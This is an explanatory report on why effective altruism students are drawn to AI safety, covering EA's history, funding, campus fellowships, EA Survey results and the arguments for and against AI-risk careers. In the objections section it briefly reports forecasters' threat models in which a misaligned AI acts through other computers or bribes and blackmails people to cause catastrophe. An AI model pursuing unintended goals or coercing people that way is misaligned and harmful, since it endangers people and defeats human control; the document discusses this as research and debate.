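# Why undergraduates in effective altruism are drawn to AI safety

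## What links effective altruism, AI safety and university groups?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to help others the most, and to act on what they find. AI safety here means work to reduce the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, including human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many people care about only one of these, but university groups connect them. Student-run EA groups teach newcomers how to compare ways of doing good, and some of those newcomers go on to plan a career in AI safety.

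### From the drowning child to cause areas

The usual starting point is the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". Singer imagines a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and could save the child but would ruin a coat. Almost everyone agrees that the passer-by should wade in. Singer argues that distance makes no moral difference, so anyone who accepts that duty should also give money to save children on the other side of the world. *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, Scott and Wall-Feng's 2023 portrait of Harvard's undergraduate EA group, describes a teaching version in which the questioner keeps making the rescue more demanding. The rescue ruins a phone as well, or the pond is a drive away, or the passer-by already saved a child last week.

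If the argument works, it shows that people should give, but it gives little guidance on where the money should go, which is the question EA added. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes how Hazem Hassan, who revived the EA club at the University of Pennsylvania, presented this question to new members by comparing two prices. Training a guide dog for one blind American cost about $40,000 in 2013, enough to pay for 2,000 operations to reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye infection that can blind, at less than $20 each.

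The first EA organisations formed around calculations like this in the late 2000s. GiveWell, which publishes a ranked list of charities, put the cost of protecting a child with seasonal malaria medicine at $7 when the Harvard students discussed it. Students also learn to ask what would happen without them. If a soup kitchen already has enough volunteers, one more barely changes how much soup it serves, so what the course calls that person's "counterfactual impact" is close to zero.

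Comparing charities leads EA members to compare whole problems, which they call cause areas. Global health, animal welfare and AI safety are examples. Members usually choose between cause areas (cause prioritisation) using three tests. Coefficient Giving (2025), the movement's main funder, lists these as importance, meaning how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply; neglectedness, meaning how little philanthropic money it already attracts; and tractability, meaning how much progress more money can buy. Many EA courses say "scale" instead of importance.

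Coefficient Giving uses lead poisoning as an example. Lead causes around a million deaths a year, about as many as malaria or tuberculosis. Until 2024 it received only $10–15 million of philanthropic money a year, less than 1% of the funding for either disease. Efforts to reduce exposure can also work. After Bangladesh's food regulator acted on contaminated turmeric, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30%.

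One of the Harvard readings expresses the three tests as a product of derivatives. In its common form the product looks like this:

*good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)*

The three factors are scale, tractability and neglectedness. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase for a field that spends $10 million a year, but only 0.1% for one that spends $1 billion. An enormous problem that almost nobody works on can therefore rank far above others, even when progress looks hard. How far to trust the ranking depends on the inputs. Blood lead levels can be measured, but Coefficient Giving concedes that formal estimates for individual grants are less informative when the goal is to reduce the probability of a global catastrophe, and that it relies more on qualitative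 comparison there.

### Why advanced AI joined the list

The central worry in AI safety is a capable system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Developers train such systems on data and feedback rather than writing out their aims line by line, and they cannot reliably check what training has produced. In a well-known thought experiment, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an all-powerful machine with the single task of making paperclips, which ends up destroying living things to use their atoms. The harm comes from great power and a badly specified goal, not malice. Researchers use the word "alignment" for making an AI system's goals match human values. Xander Davies, who co-founded Harvard's AI safety student group in 2022, described the problem more modestly to Scott and Wall-Feng. He did not think the AI of the day was about to destroy humanity, but he said nobody had a dependable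 way to stop such systems from doing things. Misuse is a separate danger, in which the system does what its user asks and the user wants help with, say, a biological weapon.

Two ideas, existential risk and longtermism, brought these dangers into a movement that had begun with malaria nets. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-term future are among the most important considerations in doing good, or the most important one. It assumes that future people matter as much as people alive now. Since they could vastly outnumber the present population, even a small cut in the risk of extinction would, on this reasoning, outweigh any health programme. AI ranks first among these risks on estimates such as Toby Ord's. His book *The Precipice*, which Harvard's group read together,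 puts the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century at 1 in 10, higher than for any other source. Brian Berkey, a philosopher at Penn who was gripped by Singer's essay at 18, told 34th Street Magazine that global poverty becomes "a rounding error" for longtermists. He does not share their view, because he sees strong arguments for improving existing lives over creating new ones. People who don't accept longtermism can still worry about AI for the sake of those already alive, if they think the danger is both large and close.

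### How the movement's centre moved

Much of the money behind the change came from one funder. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). By the time it changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion. It says it began supporting AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Existential risk from AI became a priority there in 2016, according to a July 2023 report in the Anchorage Daily News that relies on a blog post by Holden Karnofsky, then the funder's co-chief executive. Both dates are well before students commonly talked about AI.

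EA grew steadily until 2022. In November of that year, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. He had been one of EA's largest donors and was later convicted of fraud. The collapse damaged EA's reputation, but ChatGPT's release the same month made AI risk, the movement's most speculative-sounding concern, seem less speculative. The Anchorage Daily News reported that by the following summer, Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into developing people and institutions to work on rogue AI, and AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 American and European campuses within a year and a half.

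EA's shift toward AI safety seems to have gone further in attention and career advice, which are most of what a student encounters, than in grants. According to 34th Street Magazine, a plurality of EA's efforts go to AI. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement without directing it, agrees that AI safety now gets the most emphasis. But he told AFP, in an article that the Khaleej Times published as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), that global health and development has for many years received much more money. Robinson has a reason to stress the movement's breadth, since the Trump administration has attacked EA for promoting AI "doom", as Forlini reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026). Still, the older work clearly continues to get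 funding, with Coefficient Giving setting aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 alone.

### The route through a university group

Undergraduates have little to donate. Nikola Jurkovic, president of the Harvard group in 2023, told Scott and Wall-Feng that students mostly can't give away large parts of an income, and the two reporters found that undergraduate groups tend to concentrate on research and recruitment instead. Students can, however, offer careers they have not yet chosen, which have recently become more valuable to the movement. *College EA Meetups Everywhere*, an August 2026 recruiting appeal on Astral Codex Ten, a blog with a large EA readership, describes a movement with plenty of donations from people newly rich from AI but too few talented people who can turn the money into results.

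Students often first meet an EA group over free pizza. For autumn 2026, Astral Codex Ten listed 79 EA meetups at universities in 15 countries. Students who want to learn more can apply for an introductory fellowship, which is a discussion course. The standard version lasts eight weeks, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Organizer Support Program (OSP)*, the page that recruits student organisers for the autumn 2026 round. Each week, participants work through one to two and a half hours of material on their own, then meet in groups of four to eight with a more experienced moderator. Harvard's 2023 version lasted seven weeks, with global health in week two and longtermism in week five. EA Cambridge in England offered a six-week version with personal mentoring in 2024.

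Next, or at the same time, a group's organisers talk one-to-one with keen members about what to study and where to work. Some students also go to 80,000 Hours, EA's best-known careers service. It has made AI its main focus, so students who ask it how to do good in general will hear a good deal about AI.

Conferences and retreats are another link. CEA runs the EA Global conferences, which have an admissions bar, and encourages the groups it mentors to send committed members to these and to the regional EAGx events. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again* (2026) records 2,943 people at EA Global in 2025 and 3,238 at EAGx and similar events, including both students and professionals. Retreats are smaller. A weekend retreat for the American Northeast in autumn 2026 had 50 participants.

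Students who become most interested in AI usually take a second reading course, on AI safety. In 2023, many groups drew on "AI Safety Fundamentals", a curriculum that an OpenAI employee had developed. A separate AI safety group now tends to run the course. For example, the Virginia AI Security Initiative at the University of Virginia took applications in September 2026 for two introductory fellowships, one on AI safety and one on AI policy. It also offers research openings and introductions to mentors.

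The last step is research or a job. Some students join a professor's project or a research programme, and others go to non-profits or companies that hire for safety work. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in the United States, offers educational resources for newcomers at about this stage.

Gabriel Mukobi took several of these steps at Stanford, according to the Anchorage Daily News. He was working on animal welfare when he first heard that AI might wipe out humanity, and he found it hard to believe. He joined the university's EA club, watched AI systems improve through 2022, and that summer announced a campus AI alignment group, whose student-led seminar counted for course credit. Other students leave early or use the groups for their own purposes. Zazie Huml at first concluded that Harvard's group was not their community because it was so focused on longtermism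 and AI. Huml later came back and used its resources to lead projects on global health, including a study of lead exposure.

The institutions that support this route have changed since Mukobi's time. Open Philanthropy used to support EA university groups directly, partly through a fellowship that paid some of their organisers. It has since handed that work to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and closed the fellowship to new applications from EA groups at the end of 2024. CEA now gives organisers mentors, workshops and templates, and works more closely with a small set of pilot universities. McCurdy, its departing growth director, writes in *Growing requires growth* (2026) that its guiding aim for this work is "good groups at top universities year over year". A newer body, the Network for EA Support & Training (NEST), mentors organisers at a list of mostly American universities and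 pays their groups' expenses. Its co-founder Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, wants groups whose members form their own views, and contrasts these with groups that funnel recruits to particular organisations or fields.

CEA's page for organisers directs AI safety groups to a separate sponsor, the Pathfinder Fellowship, run by an organisation called Kairos. But the same students may organise for both EA and AI safety. In andrewxcai, Sefika and colleagues' *We want to run AI safety events for you!* (2026), four undergraduates offer to organise events for AI safety organisations. Between them they have founded the AI safety groups at Vanderbilt and the University of California, San Diego, run the Northeast EA retreat and helped to run Yale's introductory EA fellowship, which has 126 members.

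In 2025, about 700 people finished an introductory fellowship at the groups in CEA's main support programme, another 235 did so at the pilot universities, and 769 completed one of CEA's online courses. CEA also estimates that about 2,700 people who had recently used its programmes were making significant contributions, judged mainly by the jobs they held. These figures can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the 2,700 people got involved over several years and in many ways, and they work in every cause area, not just AI safety.

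## Are students in effective altruism really more drawn to AI safety than other members?

Students in EA groups take AI safety seriously, but so do older members, and being a student seems to make little difference in itself. People who are deeply involved in EA give AI a much higher priority than people who are only loosely attached to it, and this is the clearest divide in the movement's surveys.

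Most of the evidence comes from the EA Survey, a questionnaire for people in the movement. It dates back to 2014, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities now runs it. The 2024 round is the latest that David Moss, who leads the organisation's survey work, lists on his forum page. It opened in December 2024, so the answers predate most of the AI advances of 2025 and 2026.

### Engagement matters more than student status

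In the 2024 survey, about 1,850 people rated how much priority EA should give to various causes, on a five-point scale from no resources to top priority. AI risks tied for first with global health and poverty, with average ratings just below "near-top priority", the second-highest option. About 70% of respondents rated each of these causes near-top or top priority, with 35% choosing top priority for AI and 30% for global health. People could give the top rating to several causes, so the 35% includes some who gave another cause the same rating.

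Biosecurity, which includes preventing pandemics, had an average rating almost as high as AI's, though only 15% of respondents called it the top priority, compared with 21% for animal welfare. According to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025), at least half of respondents thought significant resources should go to each cause on the list, even the lowest-rated ones.

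To see which members rate AI highest, the researchers used multiple regression, a method that estimates how each of several traits relates to an outcome while holding the others fixed. In simplified form, their model for AI looks like this:

*AI rating = baseline + (a × age) + (b × year of joining) + (c × white) + (d × man) + (e × student) + (f × highly engaged) + unexplained remainder*

The number *e* is the expected difference between a student and a non-student who are alike on the other five traits. The number *f* is the corresponding difference between people who are highly engaged in EA and those who are not, where "highly engaged" means choosing 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of involvement. High engagement was the strongest predictor of people's priorities. Being a student was not among the notable predictors of a high rating for AI.

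In a second question, respondents divided EA's resources between broad categories. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to causes that help people alive today, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8%. The longtermist category covers every global catastrophic risk, not only AI, but people who rated AI highly also gave that category far more. Students gave marginally less to causes that help people alive today. Engagement was the only trait substantially linked to how people divided the resources.

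The same split appeared two years earlier, in the 2022 round covered by Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey*. Among highly engaged respondents, 47% gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause, and 13% gave it only to a "neartermist" one such as global poverty or mental health. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26% and 31%. Highly engaged respondents rated AI highest on average.

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, however, found no lean towards longtermist causes in a sample made up almost entirely of highly engaged members. Moss replied that the EA Survey had reached more highly engaged people and still found that they favoured those causes. He pointed to more than 500 respondents who worked at EA organisations and 800 who worked directly on a cause. Both groups rated AI and biosecurity highest. The EA Survey's larger sample carries more weight, but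 results still depend on which engaged members respond.

### Youth, and what the student figures leave out

In the 2022 data on about 3,000 people, Elsey and Moss found that younger respondents favoured longtermist causes more than older ones did, with other traits held fixed. Being a student had only minor effects. So there is little reason to expect a 21-year-old student to care more about AI than a 21-year-old member with a job. Students as a whole could still lean further towards AI than the average member, simply because they are younger.

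The link with age may not be stable. In 2024, age had no substantial connection with how people divided resources. But the 2022 analysis combined ratings of individual causes, while the 2024 analysis used percentages, so the views of younger and older members may not have converged.

University may still make a difference despite the weak student effect, because the regression compares students with non-students at the same level of engagement. If university life makes people more involved in EA, and that involvement leads them to AI safety, the whole effect appears in the estimate for engagement rather than the one for being a student.

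Some evidence supports the first half of that chain. Moss (2021), in *EA Survey 2020*, found that engagement was highest among people who joined EA at around 20, and lower among those who joined younger or older. In the raw figures, students were also more likely than others to call themselves highly engaged, but in Moss's main model, which accounts for how recently people joined, they were about as engaged as everyone else. When he looked only at the 807 people who joined between 2017 and 2019, students were again more engaged than others.

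Even so, only a large difference in engagement would produce a noticeable difference in opinion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that highly engaged members give AI an average rating of 4.2 and less engaged members give it 3.6, and that 60% of students are highly engaged, compared with 50% of other members. Students would then average 3.96 and the others 3.90, a gap of only 0.06. Moss's results do not suggest that students are far more engaged than other members.

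A more serious problem is that many non-students in the survey used to be students in EA. The median respondent in 2024 was 31 but had first got involved at 24, so many members joined at or soon after university. Comparing students with non-students therefore partly means comparing current undergraduates with those of a few years ago. If a university group persuades people to prioritise AI and they keep that view after graduating, students and non-students will look alike even if the group had a large effect. A better test would compare people who joined through a university group with people of the same age who joined another way.

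In 2024, 23.3% of the 2,078 respondents were students of some kind, but only 9.4%, fewer than 200 people, were undergraduates. Because this group is small, chance could considerably skew any estimate about undergraduates specifically.

### AI has risen as the student share has fallen

In 2015, global health and poverty was clearly the movement's leading cause. It still received the most top ratings in 2019, followed by climate change and then AI. By 2022, AI and biosecurity had almost caught up with it, and in 2024 AI matched it. Animal welfare has also gained ground since 2015.

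An influx of students can't explain the growing support for AI safety, because the survey's respondents have become older. Their average age rose from 27.4 in 2014 to 32.4 in 2024. Undergraduates made up 17.7% of respondents in 2020 and about half that share in 2024. The average rating of AI safety rose over those four years, when it should have fallen, other things being equal, if undergraduates were the main source of enthusiasm for it.

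However, a different set of people answered each round of the survey. Over 3,000 people took it in 2022, about a thousand more than in 2024. AI's average could have risen because members changed their minds, because newcomers already favoured AI, or because people who favoured other causes left or stopped answering.

In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered the question said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they had prioritised when they first got involved. Most of these people (57%) had started with global poverty, and when they had to pick one broad cause, slightly more than half chose the long-term future. Far fewer people moved the other way, since 84% of those who picked global poverty had never changed cause.

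The switchers were about four years younger than those who had not switched, and they tended to be more engaged. This age gap is probably the best evidence in the surveys that young members are unusually open to moving towards AI. But it depends on people remembering their earlier views correctly, and being younger does not mean that the switchers were undergraduates when they switched.

### Does involvement lead to the belief, or the belief to involvement?

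The link between engagement in EA and concern about AI has at least three possible causes. Members who spend more time in EA may hear more about AI and become convinced. People already worried about AI may become more involved because EA offers them jobs, research programmes and colleagues. Or unconvinced members may leave, a process called selection, which would raise the average level of concern among those who remain without anyone changing their mind.

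In the 2020 data, people's priorities were more closely related to their engagement than to how long they had been in EA. Among people who had joined in the same year, those who were more engaged were also more longtermist. So if being in the movement persuades people to care about AI, that probably depends more on what they do in it than on how many years they spend there.

The 2019 results fit this. Rethink Charity found that, with other traits held fixed, people who had received career coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future as their main cause. For members of LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a frequent topic, the difference was about 20 points. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to seek out that coaching and that forum, so the coaching and the forum may not have caused these differences.

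Some evidence suggests that people who disagree with the movement's priorities are more likely to leave. In the 2019 survey, disagreement about causes was the second most common reason people gave for losing interest in EA over the previous year. In 2024, people who rated AI higher were more satisfied with the community, while those who gave global health the highest rating were less satisfied than those who rated it in the middle of the scale.

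Less satisfied members may still stay, however. In the 2024 survey, 86% of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years. Those who gave AI a high priority were hardly more likely to expect to stay than those who gave it a low one. This is evidence against a strong selection effect, although the survey did not include people who had already left. Members also leave for reasons unrelated to causes. For instance, Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* describes a drop in satisfaction after the collapse of FTX.

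The best way to separate these possibilities would be to follow the same people over several years. The survey team tried this with political views, using respondents' accounts and email addresses to match their 2022 answers to their 2024 ones. The team could not find about three-quarters of the people who had answered in 2022 in the 2024 data. Some had presumably left EA, while others hadn't filled in the survey again or had used a different address. Tracking views on AI this way would be valuable, but it would lose most of its participants for the same reasons.

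The survey's respondents are not a random sample. The invitation, *Please take the EA Survey 2024*, was open to anyone who broadly identified with EA or was involved in it, "however loosely". Nobody knows the make-up of the whole movement, so the researchers can't check how well their respondents represent it. They suspect that less engaged people are less likely to take part. If so, the survey probably overstates how highly the average member rates AI, because more engaged members rate it higher.

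The way respondents were recruited may skew the results in the same direction. In 2024, 18.5% of respondents reached the survey through 80,000 Hours, which now concentrates on AI. When the researchers excluded them from a separate question about how members got involved in EA, the share who named 80,000 Hours as important fell from 59% to 53%. The change is modest, but it shows that how people reach the survey affects the results.

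Engagement is the best predictor of people's priorities in the surveys, but it is still a weak one. The 2019 models included group membership, gender, politics and many other traits, yet explained only 2% to 15% of the differences in those priorities. Two equally engaged members of the same age can therefore easily disagree about AI.

### How do EA students compare with other students?

Students in EA may differ a great deal from their classmates even if they don't differ much from other EA members, but the evidence on how they compare with classmates is thinner. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, 2024) reports that 40% of 326 Harvard undergraduates believed the world should treat extinction risk from AI as urgently as pandemics and nuclear war. Everyday concerns were more common, with half of the students worried that AI would hurt their job prospects and half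 that it would increase economic inequality. Among those who had taken a class on AI, about half expected AI to surpass humans at almost all tasks within 30 years.

By these figures, concern about extinction was common at Harvard well outside the EA group in 2024. With 326 responses, the 40% has a margin of error of about five points, even if the sample was random. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, which had an interest in the question, helped write the report. The figure may not apply to other universities, because Harvard already had active EA and AI safety groups.

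The difference between Harvard's 40% and the 70% of EA Survey respondents who called AI a top or near-top priority can't be treated as the effect of EA, because the two questions are too different. The Harvard students didn't have to rank AI against other problems, so they could agree that AI extinction risk is urgent and still think that charities should spend their next dollar on bed nets. The EA members had to rate AI as a use of the movement's limited resources, on a scale that they also applied to malaria and factory farming. Most EA Survey respondents have also left university, and they live in many different countries.

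EA students probably care more about AI than their classmates do, since they have joined a movement in which it is one of the two leading causes. To measure the difference, researchers would have to ask both groups the same question. They could ask whether students agree with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that used this statement word for word.

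That survey accompanied a talk of about 13 minutes by Nate Soares, who argues that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction, and a moderated conversation of about 35 minutes. Audience members scanned a code and answered the same four questions before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and rated their agreement with the statement on a five-point scale. The second questionnaire also covered how much they had already heard about the arguments, from nothing at all to expert level.

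This before-and-after design is better than the EA Survey at detecting whether an argument changes minds, because the same people answer twice within about an hour. But it can't provide a baseline for ordinary students, since the event was open to the public and people who choose to spend an evening on human extinction are unlikely to be typical of their campus. The question about earlier exposure is still worth copying. If EA students and their classmates both answered it, researchers could check whether students in the two groups who have heard the same amount about AI still disagree about it.

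### What each explanation predicts

There is little sign that students in EA are more drawn to AI safety than other members. But people who become deeply involved in EA do tend to prioritise AI, and many of them start at about undergraduate age. Any of the six explanations in the table could produce that pattern, and several could be true at once. Results that only one explanation predicts would help tell them apart.

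| Explanation | How it would work | Result that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Students hear good reasons to worry about AI and accept them. | With the same teacher, friends and job prospects, students who read a strong argument move towards AI, and students who read a flawed one do not. |
| Type of student | EA attracts people who were already likely to care about AI. | Future members rate AI higher than their classmates do before they attend a single session. |
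| Course filtering | Students who are not convinced drop out. | A course's average rating of AI rises from the first week to the last, but the students who finish give the same ratings as when they started. |
| Social influence | Students adopt the views of people they like or trust. | Students who land by chance in a discussion group full of AI safety enthusiasts move further towards AI than those in other groups, without being able to give better reasons. |
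| Money and careers | Grants, jobs and status make AI safety an attractive choice. | Applications rise when paid places multiply and fall when funders cut them, while students' estimates of the risk stay the same. |
| Urgency | The sense of a closing window pushes students to act. | Students who hear that they must act now change their plans more often than students who get the same forecasts and risk estimates without that message. |

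## Do the arguments themselves persuade students?

The simplest explanation for students' interest in AI safety is that they hear a good argument and accept it. Some students say this happened to them, and people who knew little about the subject before a Harvard talk in 2026 raised their estimates of the risk within about an hour. But people who know the arguments well rarely change each other's minds, even after months of debate. The case for an AI safety career also includes the claim that one more person would reduce the risk by a worthwhile amount, which students can't easily check.

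### The argument, premise by premise

The argument usually runs something like this:

1. There is a non-trivial chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe.
2. The catastrophe would be enormous. It could kill billions of people or end humanity.
3. Few people are working to prevent it.
4. One more capable person can make it at least slightly less likely.
5. People choosing a career should give serious weight to the options with the most expected good, meaning the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of achieving it.

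So a student with suitable abilities should consider working on AI safety.

Only the second premise could depend on longtermism, and it doesn't have to, since the deaths of the 8 billion people alive now would be an enormous loss. Longtermism matters most when the fourth premise is weak. Suppose one career lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. That is worth less than a hundredth of a life if we count only people alive today, but about a thousand lives if the future could hold a thousand trillion people.

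Many people accept the first two premises without acting on them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, in which 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Presumably very few of them changed jobs as a result. EA students seem unusual in treating the risk as a reason to choose a particular career.

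### Hazem Hassan's one in thirteen

Hazem Hassan, the president of Penn's EA club, planned to become an entrepreneur and donate his income. He told 34th Street Magazine that he began to consider AI safety instead after reading a paper from the research group of Philip Tetlock, a Penn professor who studies forecasting. In it, even sceptical forecasters put the chance of an AI disaster by 2100 at 7.6%, or about 1 in 13. Hassan compared this to a game in which two people each pick a number from 1 to 13, and half of humanity dies if the numbers match. He thought his career would obviously be worth it if it could change the odds to 1 in 13.1.

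The change is small:

*1/13 − 1/13.1 = 7.69% − 7.63% ≈ 0.06 percentage points*

That gives his career about a 1 in 1,700 chance of preventing the disaster. Half the world's population is about 4 billion people, so the expected benefit is roughly 2.3 million lives, far more than most people could hope to save by donating.

The forecast is less dramatic than Hassan's game. It comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in March 2024. The magazine dates the paper to 2025, but the forecasters did their work in April and May 2023. The project brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with an outstanding record of predicting events, and the other two were experts in the field.

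The median sceptic estimated a 7.6% chance that at least one of six bad outcomes will happen before 2100. The sceptics also estimated the chance of each outcome separately.

| Outcome before 2100 | Median sceptic's estimate |
|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 0.01% |
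| AI, or people using it, cut the population to less than half its 2023 level, without extinction | 1% |
| Well-being is very low, mainly because people use AI to do great harm | 4% |
| Well-being is very low, mainly because of AI accidents, side effects or misaligned goals | 2.5% |
| **At least one of these** | **7.6%** |

"Very low" well-being means that the median country scores below 4 out of 10 for life satisfaction in the World Happiness Report. The magazine describes this as the average global score. The median country scored about 5.7 in 2020–2022.

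The sceptics thought the chance of AI killing half of humanity or more was only about 1%, so most of the 7.6% comes from futures in which people survive but live badly. (This is approximate, because medians don't add up exactly.) They put the chance of an existential catastrophe, which the researchers defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, at 0.12%. The largest single item, at 4%, involves people misusing AI, for example to run a surveillance state. Making AI systems reliably do what their makers want would not necessarily prevent that.

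Correcting the forecast weakens Hassan's argument but doesn't defeat it. Lowering the risk from 1 in 13 to 1 in 13.1 removes about 0.8% of it. If the risk of half of humanity dying is 1 in 100, removing the same share would still save about 300,000 lives in expectation.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, that a single career could remove about 0.8% of the risk. The forecasters did not estimate this. As a rough check, suppose that everyone in AI safety contributes equally and together they halve a 1-in-13 risk. Each person's share would then be 0.06 percentage points only if the field had about 65 members. In a field of 5,000, it would be less than 0.001 points. The share would be zero if the work achieved nothing, and negative if safety research sped up dangerous AI.

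The third premise affects this calculation directly. Evan Osgood, another Penn student, learned at a summer programme before university that the world had about 100 AI safety researchers, compared with thousands working to make AI more capable. The talks there convinced him that alignment is a serious problem, and he now studies attacks on AI language models. But the count of 100 researchers is several years old, and funders and student groups have since worked hard to enlarge the field.

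Hassan once applied a stricter test to his own work. He gave up running a college advice service because college places are limited, so he would do good only if his clients were better than the applicants they displaced. By the same test, if an AI safety job has several strong applicants, the person who gets it adds only the difference between their work and what the runner-up would have done.

### Objections and replies

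Brian Berkey, the Penn philosopher who rejects longtermism, puts existing people first. If he is right, the main harm of extinction is to the people alive at the time, and the trillions who might have lived later add little. This removes the most extreme version of the second premise but doesn't affect Hassan's calculation, which counts only people alive today. Berkey himself thinks existential risks are "rightly" getting more attention. Someone who shares his ethics could still choose AI safety, but would need to believe that the risk is fairly high and that their own work would reduce it noticeably.

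Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who helped develop a first-year class on preventing human extinction, doubts the first premise. He told the Washington Post in 2023 that AI would not take over the computers it needed to end humanity, because there were "too many humans in the loop" and would be for 20 or 30 years. Samuel Ratnam, who attended the same summer programme as Osgood, points to AI agents that can already run commands on a computer, send emails and build whole apps. Such agents take people out of some parts of the loop. Worried participants in the forecasting project argued that an AI system would not need robots, because it could act through other computers or bribe and blackmail people. The sceptics replied that many important tasks would still need humans, and that physical abilities would take longer to develop than mental ones.

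Even if Edwards is right about the next 30 years, today's students would be only about 50 when that period ends. Much of the disagreement among the forecasters was also about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. But the two groups' estimates of the chance of a severe outcome over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% and 30%.

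Many sceptics also distrust long chains of theoretical reasoning. If an argument has five steps and each has a 70% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole chain has only a 17% chance. The worried participants began from a comparison with evolution, in which the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They therefore thought that building something much more capable than people would probably be dangerous.

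Differences like these are mostly about what will happen and why. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, also concludes that disagreements over AI risk mainly concern causes and predictions rather than morals. Students can therefore accept everything their EA group teaches about ethics and still reject its conclusion about AI.

Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's ethical AI team, objects that focusing on extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing, such as racist algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that both problems arise because AI systems don't behave as their programmers intended. That may be a good reason to study AI behaviour in general, but it doesn't show that a student should work on future catastrophes instead of current discrimination.

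A more surprising objection comes from the philosopher David Thorstad. He uses the term "existential risk pessimism" for the view that the risk of extinction or permanent collapse this century is high. Pessimism seems to make reducing the risk more valuable, but Thorstad argues that it can do the opposite. In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and each carries the same risk, *r*. The expected value of the whole future is then:

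*v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r*

If people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, the chance of surviving the century rises by *f × r*. Survival is worth *v ÷ r*, which covers this century and the expected value of all later ones. Multiplying the two gives the value of the reduction, *f × v*, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 1% or 20%. That is a great deal, but far less than the astronomical numbers in many longtermist arguments, because humanity probably doesn't have a very long future if every century is dangerous.

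Longtermists can reply that the danger is temporary (the "time of perils" idea). For example, humanity might learn to control advanced AI and then be much safer. If the risk is 20% this century but only 0.1% in each later one, surviving this century is worth 1,000*v*, compared with 5*v* if the risk stays at 20%. The longtermist case for AI safety therefore depends heavily on risk falling sharply and staying low, which Thorstad thinks its supporters have not shown. His objection barely applies to students who mainly want to protect people alive today, because their reasons don't depend on a long future.

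### The ideas that go with prioritising AI

If arguments drive students' interest, people who accept the underlying ideas should give AI a higher priority, and the *EA Survey* shows that they do. In 2022, respondents said whether they agreed with several ideas common in EA, and Elsey and Moss compared these answers with how respondents rated different causes. The last row of the table adds a result from the 2024 survey.

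| Idea | Agreed (2022) | Disagreed (2022) | AI rating among those who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am comfortable supporting actions with a low probability of a large impact. | 66% | 19% | Higher |
| Effects on the very long-term future matter most in doing good. | 46% | 37% | Higher |
| I am roughly risk-neutral, even if I am then more likely to have no impact. | 37% | 41% | Higher |
| Most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital or other non-biological minds. | 27% | 43% | Higher |
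| EA should defer to mainstream experts on most topics. | 23% | 46% | Lower (2024) |

Risk neutrality means treating a 1% chance of saving 100 lives as equal to saving one life for certain. Hassan's calculation depends on it, because his career would very probably not affect whether the disaster happens. More respondents rejected risk neutrality than accepted it, so many EA members have a reason to resist the argument even if they agree that the danger is real.

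The first four ideas had much weaker links with support for biosecurity and nuclear security. This is odd if longtermism alone leads people to AI safety, because a pandemic or a nuclear war could also prevent a long-term future. One possible reason is that people with many outlooks worry about pandemics and war, especially after COVID-19 and the invasion of Ukraine. The case for AI safety may have appealed more to people already comfortable with speculative reasoning.

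The links don't show that people accepted the ideas before they began to worry about AI. Someone might worry about AI first and then adopt longtermism because it supports that worry, or pick up both in the same EA group. Highly engaged respondents were more likely to accept all four ideas and older respondents were less likely, while being a student made little difference.

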